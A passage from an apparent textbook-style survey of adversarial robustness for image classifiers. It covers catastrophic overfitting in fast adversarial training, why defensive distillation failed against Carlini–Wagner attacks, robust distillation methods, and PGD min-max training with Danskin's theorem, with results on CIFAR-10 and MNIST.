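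Catastrophic overfitting is the complete failure of FGSM training. The model becomes fairly robust at first. Then, within an epoch or two, its accuracy under PGD drops to zero, even on its training images, while it remains robust to FGSM. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) reports a run in which accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0% around epoch 23, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Testing only with FGSM would have suggested that the model had become twice as robust.

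Wong and colleagues believed that the random start helped by adding variety, because plain FGSM changes each value by exactly +ε or −ε and the model never trains on anything in between. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by running PGD training with every change pushed out to +ε or −ε. Robust accuracy was 50.6%, compared with 50.5% for ordinary PGD training, so variety did not explain the benefit. They found that a random start mainly makes the total change smaller. An ordinary FGSM step of 7/255, with no randomness, did about as well as the random start when they stopped both early (45.4% and 45.6%). The random start worked up to ε = 9/255, but at 10/255 robust accuracy was zero.

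### What happens to the function near the data

FGSM relies on the gradient at the original image. If the gradient points in much the same direction everywhere within the budget, one step lands close to the worst permitted image. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured this with gradient alignment, the average of

cos(∇ₓ loss(x, y), ∇ₓ loss(x + η, y))

where η is random noise within the budget. A value of 1 means that the two gradients always point the same way, and 0 means that they are at right angles. In the run described above, alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within one epoch.

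Before the collapse, the loss around a typical image is close to linear. Afterwards, the gradient at the image is almost no help in predicting the gradient a short distance away. The model usually classifies the FGSM example correctly but misclassifies other images within the budget. Wong and colleagues found that when PGD attacked collapsed models, its changes to pixel values were more often of intermediate size, whereas on a robust model most were close to +ε or −ε. If the loss were linear, the worst perturbation would change every value that affects it by the full ε, so the intermediate changes are another sign of curvature.

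The collapse also shows a limit of the linear explanation. Near-linearity makes adversarial examples easy to find, but a network can become strongly nonlinear around its data and still have them. One-step training minimises the loss at only one point near each image, and a network can achieve a low loss there by curving its function so that the gradient leads the attack to a harmless perturbation. This effect, called gradient masking, is here an unintended result of training.

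Andriushchenko and Flammarion observed the collapse even in a tiny network with a single convolutional layer of four filters, or sets of shared weights. During the collapse, one filter turned into an edge detector that strongly amplifies fine noise. Setting that filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71, close to its value before the collapse. In deep networks, they could not find individual filters responsible for the collapse.

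Their remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty of 1 minus the alignment to the training loss. These are accuracies under PGD on CIFAR-10, without early stopping:

| Training method | Budget 8/255 | Budget 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.02% | 0.00% |
| FGSM with random start | 45.10% | 0.00% |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 47.58% | 28.88% |
| Ten-step PGD | 50.04% | 33.24% |

Under AutoAttack, the standard set of four attacks, the GradAlign models scored 44.54% and 20.56%. Their robustness was therefore real, though lower than measured with PGD. The penalty did little without adversarial training, because it controls only the direction of the gradient, and a gradient with a constant direction can still be large. It also made training about three times slower, because it requires differentiating through the gradient, and this used up much of the time that one-step training was meant to save.

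On ImageNet, plain FGSM training did not collapse at 2/255, 4/255 or 6/255. The version with a random start collapsed at 6/255, ending with 0.1% robust accuracy, compared with 20.6% for the plain version. Each result comes from a single run, but the pattern is the opposite of the one on CIFAR-10.

### Causes and cures in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have since proposed many other remedies. *SORA* (2026) groups them by strategy, such as adding noise or adapting the step size during training. Their published scores were hard to compare because the networks and training schedules differed, so Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, retrained more than twenty methods on the same networks for 100 epochs at 8/255, with no extra data. They ran each method three times. Even plain FGSM scores well above zero because they kept the version of each model that did best under PGD on held-out images.

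Later in 2026, Pan tested a new method under the same protocol in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*. The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Tiny-ImageNet is a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes and 64×64-pixel images.

| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | Minutes (CIFAR-10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 37.28% | 16.62% | 14.87% | 33 |
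| FGSM with random start | 43.09% | 21.42% | 16.33% | 32 |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 47.99% | 25.37% | 17.87% | 94 |
| NuAT | 50.10% | 14.41% | 10.20% | 49 |
| LIET | 49.99% | 26.64% | 19.88% | 43 |
| Pan's method | 50.45% | 27.15% | 20.47% | 63 |
| PGD with weight averaging | 50.49% | 26.90% | 19.77% | 117 |

LIET, a 2025 method, removes label information during training. It roughly matches PGD training on all three data sets in less than half the time. NuAT, which penalises differences between the outputs for clean and altered images, does well on CIFAR-10 but badly on the harder sets. On Tiny-ImageNet, GradAlign took longer than PGD training itself. Results can also vary widely between runs, which the averages don't show. On CIFAR-10, the standard deviation of robust accuracy across runs was 5.3 points for training with a random start and 25.3 points for a method called ELLE.

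*Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) uses less compute by replacing the sign step with one based on a different norm. Training takes 1.02 times the compute of plain FGSM training. With a noisy start and an added consistency term, the method reached 49.62% on CIFAR-10 in the same benchmark.

Pan's paper also gives the most detailed account so far of how the collapse happens. Pan retrained a network with plain FGSM and saved it every 100 batches, together with a moving average of its weights in which each update counted for 0.05%. Between two consecutive saved copies, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The averaged weights kept a PGD accuracy of 44–46% throughout. The FGSM and PGD directions gradually diverged over the 200 to 300 batches before the collapse, which gave a brief warning. Images on which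 the correct class had only a small lead tended to fail first.

Pan then interpolated in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones, computing fresh FGSM examples at each point. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its starting level, while robust accuracy fell by 69–77%. Pan concludes that the weights drift in directions where the loss hardly changes, so training doesn't pull them back.

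Training may gain something from the collapse. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's run, accuracy under FGSM doubled, which should lower the loss considerably. Label smoothing may have hidden some of the gain in Pan's runs, because it trains the model towards less than full confidence and keeps the loss well above zero even for correct answers. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that after the collapse the network has lost nearly all the features that several classes share.

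Pan's remedy is to check accuracy under PGD after each epoch and reset the weights to their average if accuracy has fallen more than 8 points below its best. The result is sensitive to the timing of the reset. One run finished with 50.61% accuracy under AutoAttack using the 8-point threshold, but only 7.94% using a 10-point threshold, which delayed the reset by one epoch. By then, the average had already deteriorated.

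The reset works only on top of a training method that also penalises differences between clean and adversarial logits. On CIFAR-10, that method collapsed in two of four runs without the reset and in none of four with it, although Pan notes that four runs without a collapse are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 53%. The reset was never triggered on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, so the good results there come from the underlying method. The reset doesn't work for plain FGSM training because the average there eventually drifts too. In one collapsed run of the underlying method, accuracy under PGD stayed high on the held-out images while robustness on the test images disappeared, so the check would have missed the collapse.

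## Defensive distillation and why it failed

One-step adversarial training can accidentally mask a network's gradient. Defensive distillation masked it more simply, by making the gradient too small for a computer to store.

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean proposed ordinary distillation in 2015 as a way to make networks smaller. A large network, the teacher, learns the task in the usual way. Its output probabilities for each training image serve as "soft labels", which a smaller network, the student, learns to reproduce. A soft label holds more information than the name of a class. For a badly written 7, it might give 60% to "7" and 40% to "1", from which the student can learn that the two digits look alike. A well-trained teacher usually puts almost all its probability on one class, so both networks train at a softmax temperature above 1, which makes the smaller probabilities easier to learn from.

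### Four steps and an argument about gradients

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, used the same procedure for a different purpose. Their student had the same architecture as the teacher, so nothing got smaller. The steps are:

1. Train a network on the ordinary labels, with the softmax at a high temperature T.
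2. Run this network on the training images, still at T, and record its probabilities as soft labels.
3. Train a second network of the same architecture on the soft labels, again at T.
4. Deploy the second network at temperature 1.

The defence requires one extra training run but no adversarial examples, and it doesn't slow the finished network down. Papernot and colleagues expected soft labels to stop the second network from fitting its training images too tightly, and the high temperature to make it less sensitive to small changes in the input.

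The argument about temperature concerns the Jacobian, the table of rates at which each output probability changes with each input value. Write zᵢ for the logit of class i and pᵢ for its probability at temperature T. Differentiating the softmax formula gives

∂pᵢ/∂xⱼ = (1/T) · pᵢ · Σₗ pₗ · (∂zᵢ/∂xⱼ − ∂zₗ/∂xⱼ)

Papernot and colleagues concluded that, for fixed logits, raising the temperature T shrinks every entry of the Jacobian, both because of the factor 1/T and because the softmax divides the logits by T before exponentiating them. In step 4 the temperature returns to 1 and the factor 1/T disappears. They expected the low sensitivity to persist because training had already encoded it in the weights, but they called this an intuition that needed further formal analysis.

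### The first results

They tested the defence with their own attack, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA). It uses the Jacobian to pick the few input values that do most to push an image towards a chosen wrong class, and changes those values by a large amount. It could alter up to 112 values per image. For each network, they tried to get each of 100 test images misclassified as each of the nine other classes.

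| Training | Attack success, MNIST | Attack success, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| Distillation, T = 1 | 91% | 92.78% |
| Distillation, T = 5 | 24.67% | 67% |
| Distillation, T = 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| Distillation, T = 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

Distillation barely changed clean accuracy. At T = 20, accuracy was 99.05% on MNIST, down from 99.51% without distillation, and on CIFAR-10 it rose from 80.95% to 81.39%. A follow-up paper, *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016), reported similar protection against FGSM. With a budget of 0.3 on MNIST, the attack's success rate fell from 88.03% to under 1.5% at T = 100.

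Nearly all the protection came from the temperature. The network in the T = 1 row was also trained on soft labels, but the attack succeeded against it about as often as it did without distillation.

Papernot and colleagues also measured the gradients and found that distillation reduced them by a factor of up to 10³⁰. The number of CIFAR-10 test images with an average gradient size below 10⁻⁴⁰ rose from 8 out of 10,000 without distillation to 7,908 at T = 100. The experiments used 32-bit numbers, which can't represent positive values smaller than about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the gradient was almost zero for most images. But the network still classified cats and ships differently, so its output had to change steeply somewhere between them.

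Defensive distillation raised the estimated average share of pixels an attacker had to alter in an MNIST image from 1.55% to 14.08%. The new figure is very close to the search limit of 112 pixels (14.3% of the image), so it may largely reflect searches that reached that limit.

### Where the argument breaks

The Jacobian argument assumes that the logits stay fixed as the temperature rises, but training changes them. A network trained at T = 100 can cancel the division by T by making its logits 100 times larger, and doing so lowers the loss. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, checked this on MNIST by summing the absolute values of each image's ten logits. The sum averaged 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for one distilled at T = 100, about 83 times as much.

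During training, the larger logits offset the factor 1/T, so the network is about as sensitive as any other. When the temperature returns to 1, the logits are no longer divided by T but stay large. The softmax then gives the top class a probability so close to 1 that small changes in the logits make no visible difference.

For example, with two classes, let m be the correct class's logit minus the other's. The loss is ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ), which falls at a rate of 1/(1 + eᵐ) as m grows.

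- For an ordinary network with a lead of 5, this slope is about 0.0067. That is small, but an attacker can easily use it.
- For a distilled network with a lead of 500, the slope is about 10⁻²¹⁷. In 32-bit arithmetic the computer stores it as zero.

Making every logit 100 times larger multiplies both the lead and its slope by 100, so the decision boundary does not move, and every adversarial example for the ordinary network also works on the distilled one. If the ordinary network's lead shrinks by 10 per unit of distance in the worst direction, the distilled network's shrinks by 1,000, and both reach zero at a distance of 0.5.

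The distilled network's output is steeper than the ordinary network's at the boundary. Both classes have a probability of one half there, so the probability of the correct class changes at a quarter of the rate at which the lead changes. That is 2.5 per unit of distance for the ordinary network and 250 for the distilled one. The distilled network's output is almost perfectly flat around the image and then falls sharply at the old boundary.

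FGSM shows that the protection is superficial. The attack uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so an entry of 10⁻²¹⁷ would work as well as one of 0.0067 if the computer could store it. Instead, the computer rounds the entry to zero, which has no sign, so the attack leaves the image unchanged.

Raising the temperature T doesn't always shrink the Jacobian, even for fixed logits. With two classes and a logit lead of 5, raising T from 1 to 20 nearly doubles the rate at which the probability changes with the lead, from 0.0066 to 0.0123. Softening the probabilities increases this rate by more than the factor 1/T reduces it, and the reverse is true only at higher temperatures.

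### Restoring the gradient

An attacker who has the weights can divide the logits by T before computing the softmax. In the example, this reduces the lead from 500 back to 5 and restores the gradient. Dividing by T doesn't change which logit is highest, so an image that fools the rescaled network also fools the deployed one.

Carlini and Wagner modified JSMA along these lines. The original JSMA used the logits, so the softmax could not flatten its gradient, but it still failed on distilled networks because it treated all changes in the logits as equally important. If a pixel helped the target class but also raised a very unlikely class from −40 to −20, the attack might reject that pixel, although the second change has no effect on the answer. Larger logits made this flaw worse. Carlini and Wagner therefore used the gradient of the softmax output after dividing the logits by T. They also simplified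 the rule for choosing pixels and changed one pixel at a time instead of two.

Carlini and Wagner's attack made a network distilled at T = 100 misclassify 96.4% of images as a chosen wrong class, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. It also worked at every other temperature they tried between 1 and 100. On an undistilled network, it succeeded 86% of the time and changed an average of 45 pixels, compared with about 36 on the distilled one. They warned that this comparison is not quite fair because they had tuned the attack to the distilled network. Still, the results provide no evidence that distillation made the network harder to attack.

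### The stronger attacks of 2017

That attack needed a repair made for one defence. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, which appeared at a security conference in 2017, Carlini and Wagner built general attacks that never depend on the softmax. The one for L2 distance looks for a change δ that minimises

‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ), where f(x′) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ zᵢ(x′) − zₜ(x′), −κ )

Here t is the wrong class the attacker wants. With κ = 0, f is the amount by which the largest other logit exceeds the target's, and it reaches zero when the network outputs t. A positive κ makes the search continue until the target's logit exceeds all others by κ. The constant c sets how much weight the search gives to reaching t compared with keeping the change small.

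This has the same form as Szegedy and colleagues' search, but with a difference of logits in place of the cross-entropy loss. Carlini and Wagner compared seven choices of f, and the best found changes about a third as large as those found by the worst, which was cross-entropy, the usual choice. The gradient of cross-entropy is tiny near the original image and grows exponentially as the search moves away from it. A c large enough to start the search is therefore soon far too large, and the search then moves quickly to a wrong answer while doing little to keep the change small. A difference of logits changes almost linearly during the search, so one value of c works throughout.

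The attack also has to keep every pixel between 0 and 1. Carlini and Wagner wrote each pixel as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which always lies in that range, and let the optimiser vary w freely. They tried 20 values of c for each image, narrowing the range of c each time, and could restart the optimiser from several random points near the original image.

The L0 attack is built on the L2 attack. After each successful search, it finds the pixel whose change contributed least, prevents that pixel from changing again, and repeats the search until it finds no adversarial example. This leaves a small set of pixels that is enough to fool the network. For L-infinity, an optimiser that penalises only the largest change tends to swing back and forth between two pixels. The L-infinity attack instead penalises every change above a threshold and lowers the threshold by a tenth after each success.

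All three attacks succeeded on every image, with or without distillation. The table gives the average change they needed when the target class was chosen at random.

| Attack | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 (pixels changed) | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| L2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| L-infinity | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

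Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation adds almost no value. This slightly understates its effect on CIFAR-10, where it increased the L2 and L-infinity distances by about 80%. The average change was still only about 6 steps out of 255, which is hard to see.

They also trained MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100. JSMA failed more often as the temperature rose, just as Papernot and colleagues had found. But the average distance to the adversarial examples that the new L2 attack found had a correlation of only −0.05 with temperature. Raising the temperature made adversarial examples harder for JSMA to find without measurably increasing their distance from the original inputs.

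Another test avoided using the distilled network's gradients. Carlini and Wagner made adversarial examples on an ordinary network, raising the parameter κ so that it misclassified them with higher confidence, and then gave them to the distilled network. At κ = 40, all of them fooled it. Between two ordinary networks, κ = 20 was enough for nearly all to transfer, so distillation made transfer somewhat harder, but an attacker could overcome this by raising κ.

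Dividing the logits by T should make FGSM work against distilled networks too, but Carlini and Wagner reported that distillation still resisted it, and they could not explain why. This doesn't help the defence, since an attacker can use another method.

### The 2017 revision

Papernot and McDaniel (2017), in *Extending Defensive Distillation*, acknowledged that attackers could evade the original defence by transferring examples from a substitute model or by using optimisation attacks that are not blocked by the masked gradients. Their new version still trained two networks in sequence, but trained both at T = 1 instead of a high temperature.

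The first network now processes each training image 20 times with dropout switched on, so that different random units are missing each time, and the variance of its logits measures its uncertainty. The second network has an additional "outlier" class. Let u be the uncertainty for an image divided by the largest uncertainty in the training set. The image's new label assigns a probability of 1 − 0.9u to the correct class and 0.9u to the outlier class. The training loss also has an additional term that acts on the gap between the correct logit and the largest incorrect logit, to deal with very small perturbations.

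With the defence, clean accuracy on MNIST was 97.28%, compared with 98.41% without it, and the network rejected fewer than 1% of clean images as outliers. An undefended network misclassified between 90.8% and 96.0% of adversarial images, depending on the attack. The defended network either recognised the digit or flagged the image as an outlier for a large share of the images that FGSM or JSMA had changed by less than 4 in L2 norm. Carlini and Wagner's attack still succeeded at some settings of κ (from 2 to 2.5).

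Papernot and McDaniel also attacked the network with adversarial images made on substitute networks, some defended and some not. These images fooled it about as often as direct attacks did. If the defence had merely masked the gradient, they should have fooled it clearly more often, so the result is fair evidence that the new version avoided this fault. It is weak evidence of general robustness, because the evaluation used only existing attacks and one data set, MNIST. Papernot and McDaniel called the evaluation preliminary.

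### Distilling from a robust teacher

Distillation later proved useful for transferring robustness from one network to another. Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Adversarially Robust Distillation*. They first repeated defensive distillation on CIFAR-10 with an ordinary teacher and T = 30, and the teacher and students all had 0.0% robust accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack. They then used an adversarially trained teacher with a robust accuracy of 44.46%. A student of the same architecture reached 40.13%, and a much smaller one, MobileNetV2, reached 38.21%, although neither saw an adversarial example during training.

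Distillation trains a student to copy its teacher's function, so the result depends on the teacher. An ordinary teacher's function is unstable near the data. Papernot and colleagues had noted that ideal training would make the second network identical to the first, so perfect defensive distillation would have reproduced every adversarial example of an unprotected network. A robust teacher has already learned from adversarial examples, so its outputs are worth copying. *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation* (2026) likewise describes adversarial training as producing the robustness and distillation as transferring it.

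Copying a robust teacher on clean images alone is unreliable, however. When Goldblum and colleagues used a larger teacher with a robust accuracy of 45.75%, its MobileNetV2 student reached only 5.46%. A student can match the teacher's output at each training image and still have a much steeper slope there. In *How and When Adversarial Robustness Transfers in Knowledge Distillation?*, Shao, Yi and colleagues (2021) therefore trained the student to match the teacher's input gradient too. On CIFAR-10 this raised a student's robust accuracy from 5.97% to 17.81%. They proved that a student is at least as robust as its teacher if it matches the teacher's outputs and gradients perfectly and both networks are linear across the region in question, though real students meet neither condition exactly.

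The more effective remedy is to compare the two networks on changed images. Goldblum and colleagues' method, ARD, minimises

α · T² · KL( student(x + δ), teacher(x) ) + (1 − α) · loss( student(x), y )

where KL measures the difference between two sets of probabilities, and δ is the change within the budget that most increases the student's loss. In most of their experiments α was 1, which removes the second term. The student has to give, on its own worst-case image, the answer that the teacher gives on the clean one. This is adversarial training with the teacher's probabilities in place of the hard label. It raised the MobileNetV2 student of the first robust teacher from 38.21% to 50.22%, above the teacher itself.

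### Robust distillation in 2025 and 2026

For comparison, *Collaboratively Guided Adversarial Robust Distillation with Teacher-Favorable Examples* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents CGARD, a method that searches for two altered versions of each training image. The first is meant to fool the student. The second must leave the teacher at least as confident in the correct class as it is on the clean image. The search makes the student's output on the first differ as much as possible from the teacher's output on the second. The student is then trained on the first image to match the teacher's outputs for both altered images.

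The table shows results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The teacher is a WideResNet-34-10, and all the other rows are for the smaller ResNet-18.

| Network and training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 84.75% | 54.33% |
| Ordinary training | 95.28% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | 82.50% | 48.04% |
| The teacher's own training method | 83.43% | 50.01% |
| ARD (2019) | 83.29% | 50.01% |
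| AdaAD (2023) | 84.28% | 52.02% |
| CGARD | 82.96% | 52.46% |

The best student comes within two points of its teacher. It gains 4.4 points over standard adversarial training, but part of that comes from the better training method used for the teacher, which brings a ResNet-18 to 50.01% without distillation. Distillation itself adds about 2.5 points. The even smaller MobileNetV2 benefits more, reaching 50.86% with CGARD compared with 47.12% with the teacher's training method alone.

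A more robust teacher can produce a less robust student. Lee and Chung (2025), in *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*, took teachers from the RobustBench ranking and distilled each into a ResNet-18 with the same method. For each teacher, they measured how often the student's adversarial examples transferred to the teacher. They counted an example as transferable if the teacher's output on it was at least as close to its output under a direct attack as to its output on the clean image.

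| Teacher's robust accuracy | Student's robust accuracy | Transferable examples |
|---|---|---|
| 73.71% | 44.07% | 19.9% |
| 64.20% | 50.94% | 67.7% |
| 63.38% | 41.08% | 14.9% |
| 56.94% | 52.21% | 98.1% |

The students of the first and third teachers did worse than the 46.46% reached by a ResNet-18 trained without a teacher, using TRADES, a variant of adversarial training. Teacher size doesn't explain the pattern. The unhelpful teachers were very confident even on images that fooled the student, so their soft labels were almost the same as hard ones. Their students did well on adversarial versions of the training images but badly on those of the test images. Lee and Chung tested whether confidence was a cause by mixing increasing amounts of the true label into a helpful teacher's outputs. The more they added, the more the student overfitted.

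Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, trace the harm to particular training images. They trained 60 ResNet-18 networks by six methods and found 5,217 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images that every network got wrong under attack. For the larger WideResNet-34-10, the number was 1,559, which suggests that many of these images are too hard for a small network to learn robustly rather than bad data. If the teacher is confident about such an image, the student can match it only by memorising accidental details, which an attacker can exploit. Matching an unsure teacher requires little memorisation. Lee and Chung proved this for a simplified two-layer network that cannot represent one of the features its teacher uses.

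Lee and Chung then compared two real teachers across five distillation methods. Students averaged 50.59% accuracy under AutoAttack with the teacher that was unsure about the hard images, and 40.68% with the confident one. The teachers also differ in other ways, but when the researchers put more of the hard images into the training set, only the confident teacher's student got worse. Papernot and colleagues were therefore partly right about soft labels, which can prevent overfitting provided the teacher is robust and the student trains on adversarial examples.

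The 2025 paper's remedy, SAAD, gives more weight to images on which the teacher is less certain after the student's attack. With the 73.71% teacher, SAAD raised the student's robust accuracy to 50.34%, from 44.94% with the method it builds on. Even with SAAD, a larger network trained in the same way as the 56.94% teacher produced a better student, with 52.69% robust accuracy.

Lee and Chung also tested for gradient masking, the fault that made defensive distillation fail. They attacked a SAAD student with three methods that do not need its gradients, and it classified between 55.47% and 60.00% of the images correctly. Under AutoAttack, which does use gradients, it classified 50.35% correctly. If a network masked its gradients, the gradient-free attacks would tend to do more damage than AutoAttack.

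## Min-max training against a multi-step attack

Defensive distillation made adversarial examples harder to find without removing them. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started instead from a precise statement of what a robust network has to achieve:

minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in S of loss(θ, x + δ, y) ]

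Here θ stands for the network's weights and S for the set of permitted changes, such as all changes of at most 8/255 per value. In the inner maximisation, the attacker looks for the permitted change that most increases the loss on an image. In the outer minimisation, the trainer chooses weights to keep even that loss low. Together they form a saddle-point, or min-max, problem.

If the largest loss within the budget is below ln 2, or about 0.69, the correct class keeps more than half the probability under every permitted change, so no permitted attack can succeed on that image. This guarantee requires solving the inner maximization exactly. In practice, training uses the loss that some attack reached, which may be lower than the true maximum.

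### One training step

FGSM solves the inner problem only if the loss is linear within the budget. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ loss(θ, xₜ, y)) )

The number α is the step size, and Π moves the result to the nearest permitted image. For an L-infinity budget, that means clipping each value to within ε of its original. (The word "descent" is there because raising the loss is the same as descending on its negative.)

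For CIFAR-10, one training step went as follows:

1. Start each image in the batch from a random point within the budget of 8/255.
2. With the weights fixed, take seven PGD steps of 2/255.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights at the resulting images, and update the weights as in ordinary training.

Each PGD step requires a forward and a backward pass through the network, as does the weight update. Training with seven PGD steps therefore takes about eight times as much computation as ordinary training. On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of size 0.01, which takes about 41 times as much. They ran the attack only once per image in each batch, because each image gets a new random start the next time it comes up.

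A small example shows what the extra steps can gain. Suppose an image has only two values, and changing them by a and b changes the loss by

a − 2b + 15ab

with a and b each limited to 0.3 in size. At the original image the gradient is (1, −2), so FGSM raises a and lowers b by the full 0.3. At (0.3, −0.3), however, the loss has fallen by 0.45, because the product term outweighs the other two. Training on that example would mean training on an easier image than the original.

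PGD with steps of 0.1, started from the original image, sets off in the same direction but corrects itself after one step:

| Step | a | b | Gradient at this point | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | (1, −2) | 0 |
| 1 | 0.1 | −0.1 | (−0.5, −0.5) | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.2 | (−2, −2) | 0.40 |
| 3 | −0.1 | −0.3 | (−3.5, −3.5) | 0.95 |
| 4 | −0.2 | −0.3 | (−3.5, −5) | 1.30 |
| 5 | −0.3 | −0.3 | (−3.5, −6.5) | 1.65 |

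The clipping holds b at −0.3 from the third step on. The final point is the true maximum, but PGD doesn't always reach it. From a start at (0.2, 0.1), PGD moves to (0.3, 0.3), where the loss has risen by only 1.05 and no small permitted move raises the loss further. Testers therefore often run PGD from several random starts and count the attack as successful if any run succeeds.

### Many maxima of similar height

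PGD approximates the worst-case loss well only if the local maxima it finds have similar values. Mądry and colleagues tested this by running PGD from 100,000 random starts around each of five test images from MNIST and CIFAR-10. For each image, the final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers. They were also much lower on adversarially trained networks than on ordinary ones.

The runs ended at different maxima, about as far apart as random points within the budget. The angles between them were close to 90 degrees, as they nearly always are between unrelated directions in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. On the straight line between two maxima, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above its value at a random point.

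From this, Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would find much higher losses than PGD does. If so, a network that resists PGD would also resist all such attacks. They compared this with modern cryptography, which is designed to be secure only against attackers with limited computing power.

They acknowledged that isolated higher maxima might exist. Accuracy can also fall with more runs even when the runs reach similar losses, because an example counts as misclassified if any run crosses the decision boundary. On their MNIST network, accuracy was 93.2% under a single run of 40-step PGD and 90.4% under 20 runs.

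### Danskin's theorem

Step 3 of the training procedure holds the altered image fixed while updating the weights. But changing the weights may also change which perturbation is worst, so it isn't obvious that the update lowers the worst-case loss.

Danskin's theorem, published in 1967, justifies the update under certain conditions. The set of permitted perturbations must be compact, as it is under a budget in any of the usual norms. The loss must be differentiable in the weights, with a gradient that varies continuously in both the weights and the perturbation. If a single perturbation δ* gives the highest loss, the gradient of the worst-case loss is the gradient of the ordinary loss at x + δ*.

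Real networks break these conditions in several ways. For example, ReLUs and max pooling create kinks in the loss where it has no gradient. Mądry and colleagues argued that the kinks take up no volume, so training should never land exactly on one.

PGD also finds only approximate local maxima. They argued that a local maximum is the true maximum over some smaller region, so the update at least makes progress against an attacker confined to that region. However, *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives an example in which the gradient at a suboptimal perturbation is zero, so training can't proceed.

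Ties cause trouble even when the attack is perfect. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, gave a counterexample to the corollary that Mądry and colleagues had drawn from the theorem. A simple case shows the problem. Suppose perturbations A and B both give a loss of 1, the highest possible, and that changing two of the weights by u and v gives these losses:

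- under A: 1 + u
- under B: 1 − 2u + 3v

If the attack returns A, the gradient is (1, 0), so training lowers u. Lowering it by 0.1 reduces A's loss to 0.9 but raises B's to 1.2, so the worst-case loss increases. If the attack returns B, the update raises u, which raises A's loss. A smaller learning rate doesn't help. Lowering both weights by 0.1 would reduce both losses to 0.9, but finding that direction requires knowing about both perturbations.

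The corollary's proof shows that moving the weights along the gradient raises the worst-case loss. The faulty step is the inference that moving them the opposite way lowers it. When there is a tie, both moves can raise it.

As a remedy, Latorre and colleagues proposed Danskin's Descent Direction, which looks for a direction that works against several perturbations at once. On CIFAR-10, networks with smooth activation functions and no batch normalisation (a standard rescaling of values inside the network) gained robustness faster early in training with this method than with PGD training. PGD training still did better for ReLU networks with batch normalisation, and they noted that current theory can't explain why.

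Exact ties may be rare, but near-ties have a similar effect, because a tiny change in the weights can make a distant perturbation the worst one. Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020) proved in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* that this can make the gradient of the worst-case loss jump, by an amount that can grow in proportion to the budget.

Liu and colleagues give an example with one input value, x = 1, one weight θ, and the loss ln(1 + exp(θx)). At θ = 0, the slope of this loss with respect to θ is x/2. With an attack budget of ε, the worst input is 1 + ε when θ is just above zero and 1 − ε when it is just below. As θ rises through zero, the slope therefore jumps from 0.2 to 0.8 with a budget of 0.6, and from −0.1 to 1.1 with a budget of 1.2. In the second case the worst-case loss is lowest at θ = 0, where the model gives every input the same answer. They proved that all linear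 classifiers end up this way if the budget is large enough.

Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) proved in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* that, even with a linear classifier, training may not converge if the attacker and classifier take turns giving their best response to each other, although a robust solution exists. *AT-Field* (2026) proves that training images in different batches can work against each other and make gradient descent cycle.

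The method works better in practice than this theory suggests. Mądry and colleagues saw the loss on adversarial training images fall steadily for both MNIST and CIFAR-10. The evidence that the outer problem can be solved is therefore mainly experimental.

### Larger networks

A robust network has to separate whole neighbourhoods of images instead of single points, which can require a more complicated decision boundary. Mądry and colleagues therefore expected robust training to need larger networks. On MNIST they started with a tiny convolutional network, with two filters in its first layer and four in its second, and kept doubling its size. The smallest networks could learn to classify clean digits, but under PGD training at a budget of 0.3 they gave every image the same label. As the networks grew, the loss on adversarial examples fell.

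On CIFAR-10, they compared a standard residual network with one whose layers were ten times as wide. These are accuracies at 8/255:

| Network and training | Clean | FGSM | 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width, ordinary training | 92.7% | 27.5% | 0.8% |
| Standard width, FGSM training | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% |
| Standard width, PGD training | 79.4% | 51.7% | 43.7% |
| Wide, ordinary training | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
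| Wide, FGSM training | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
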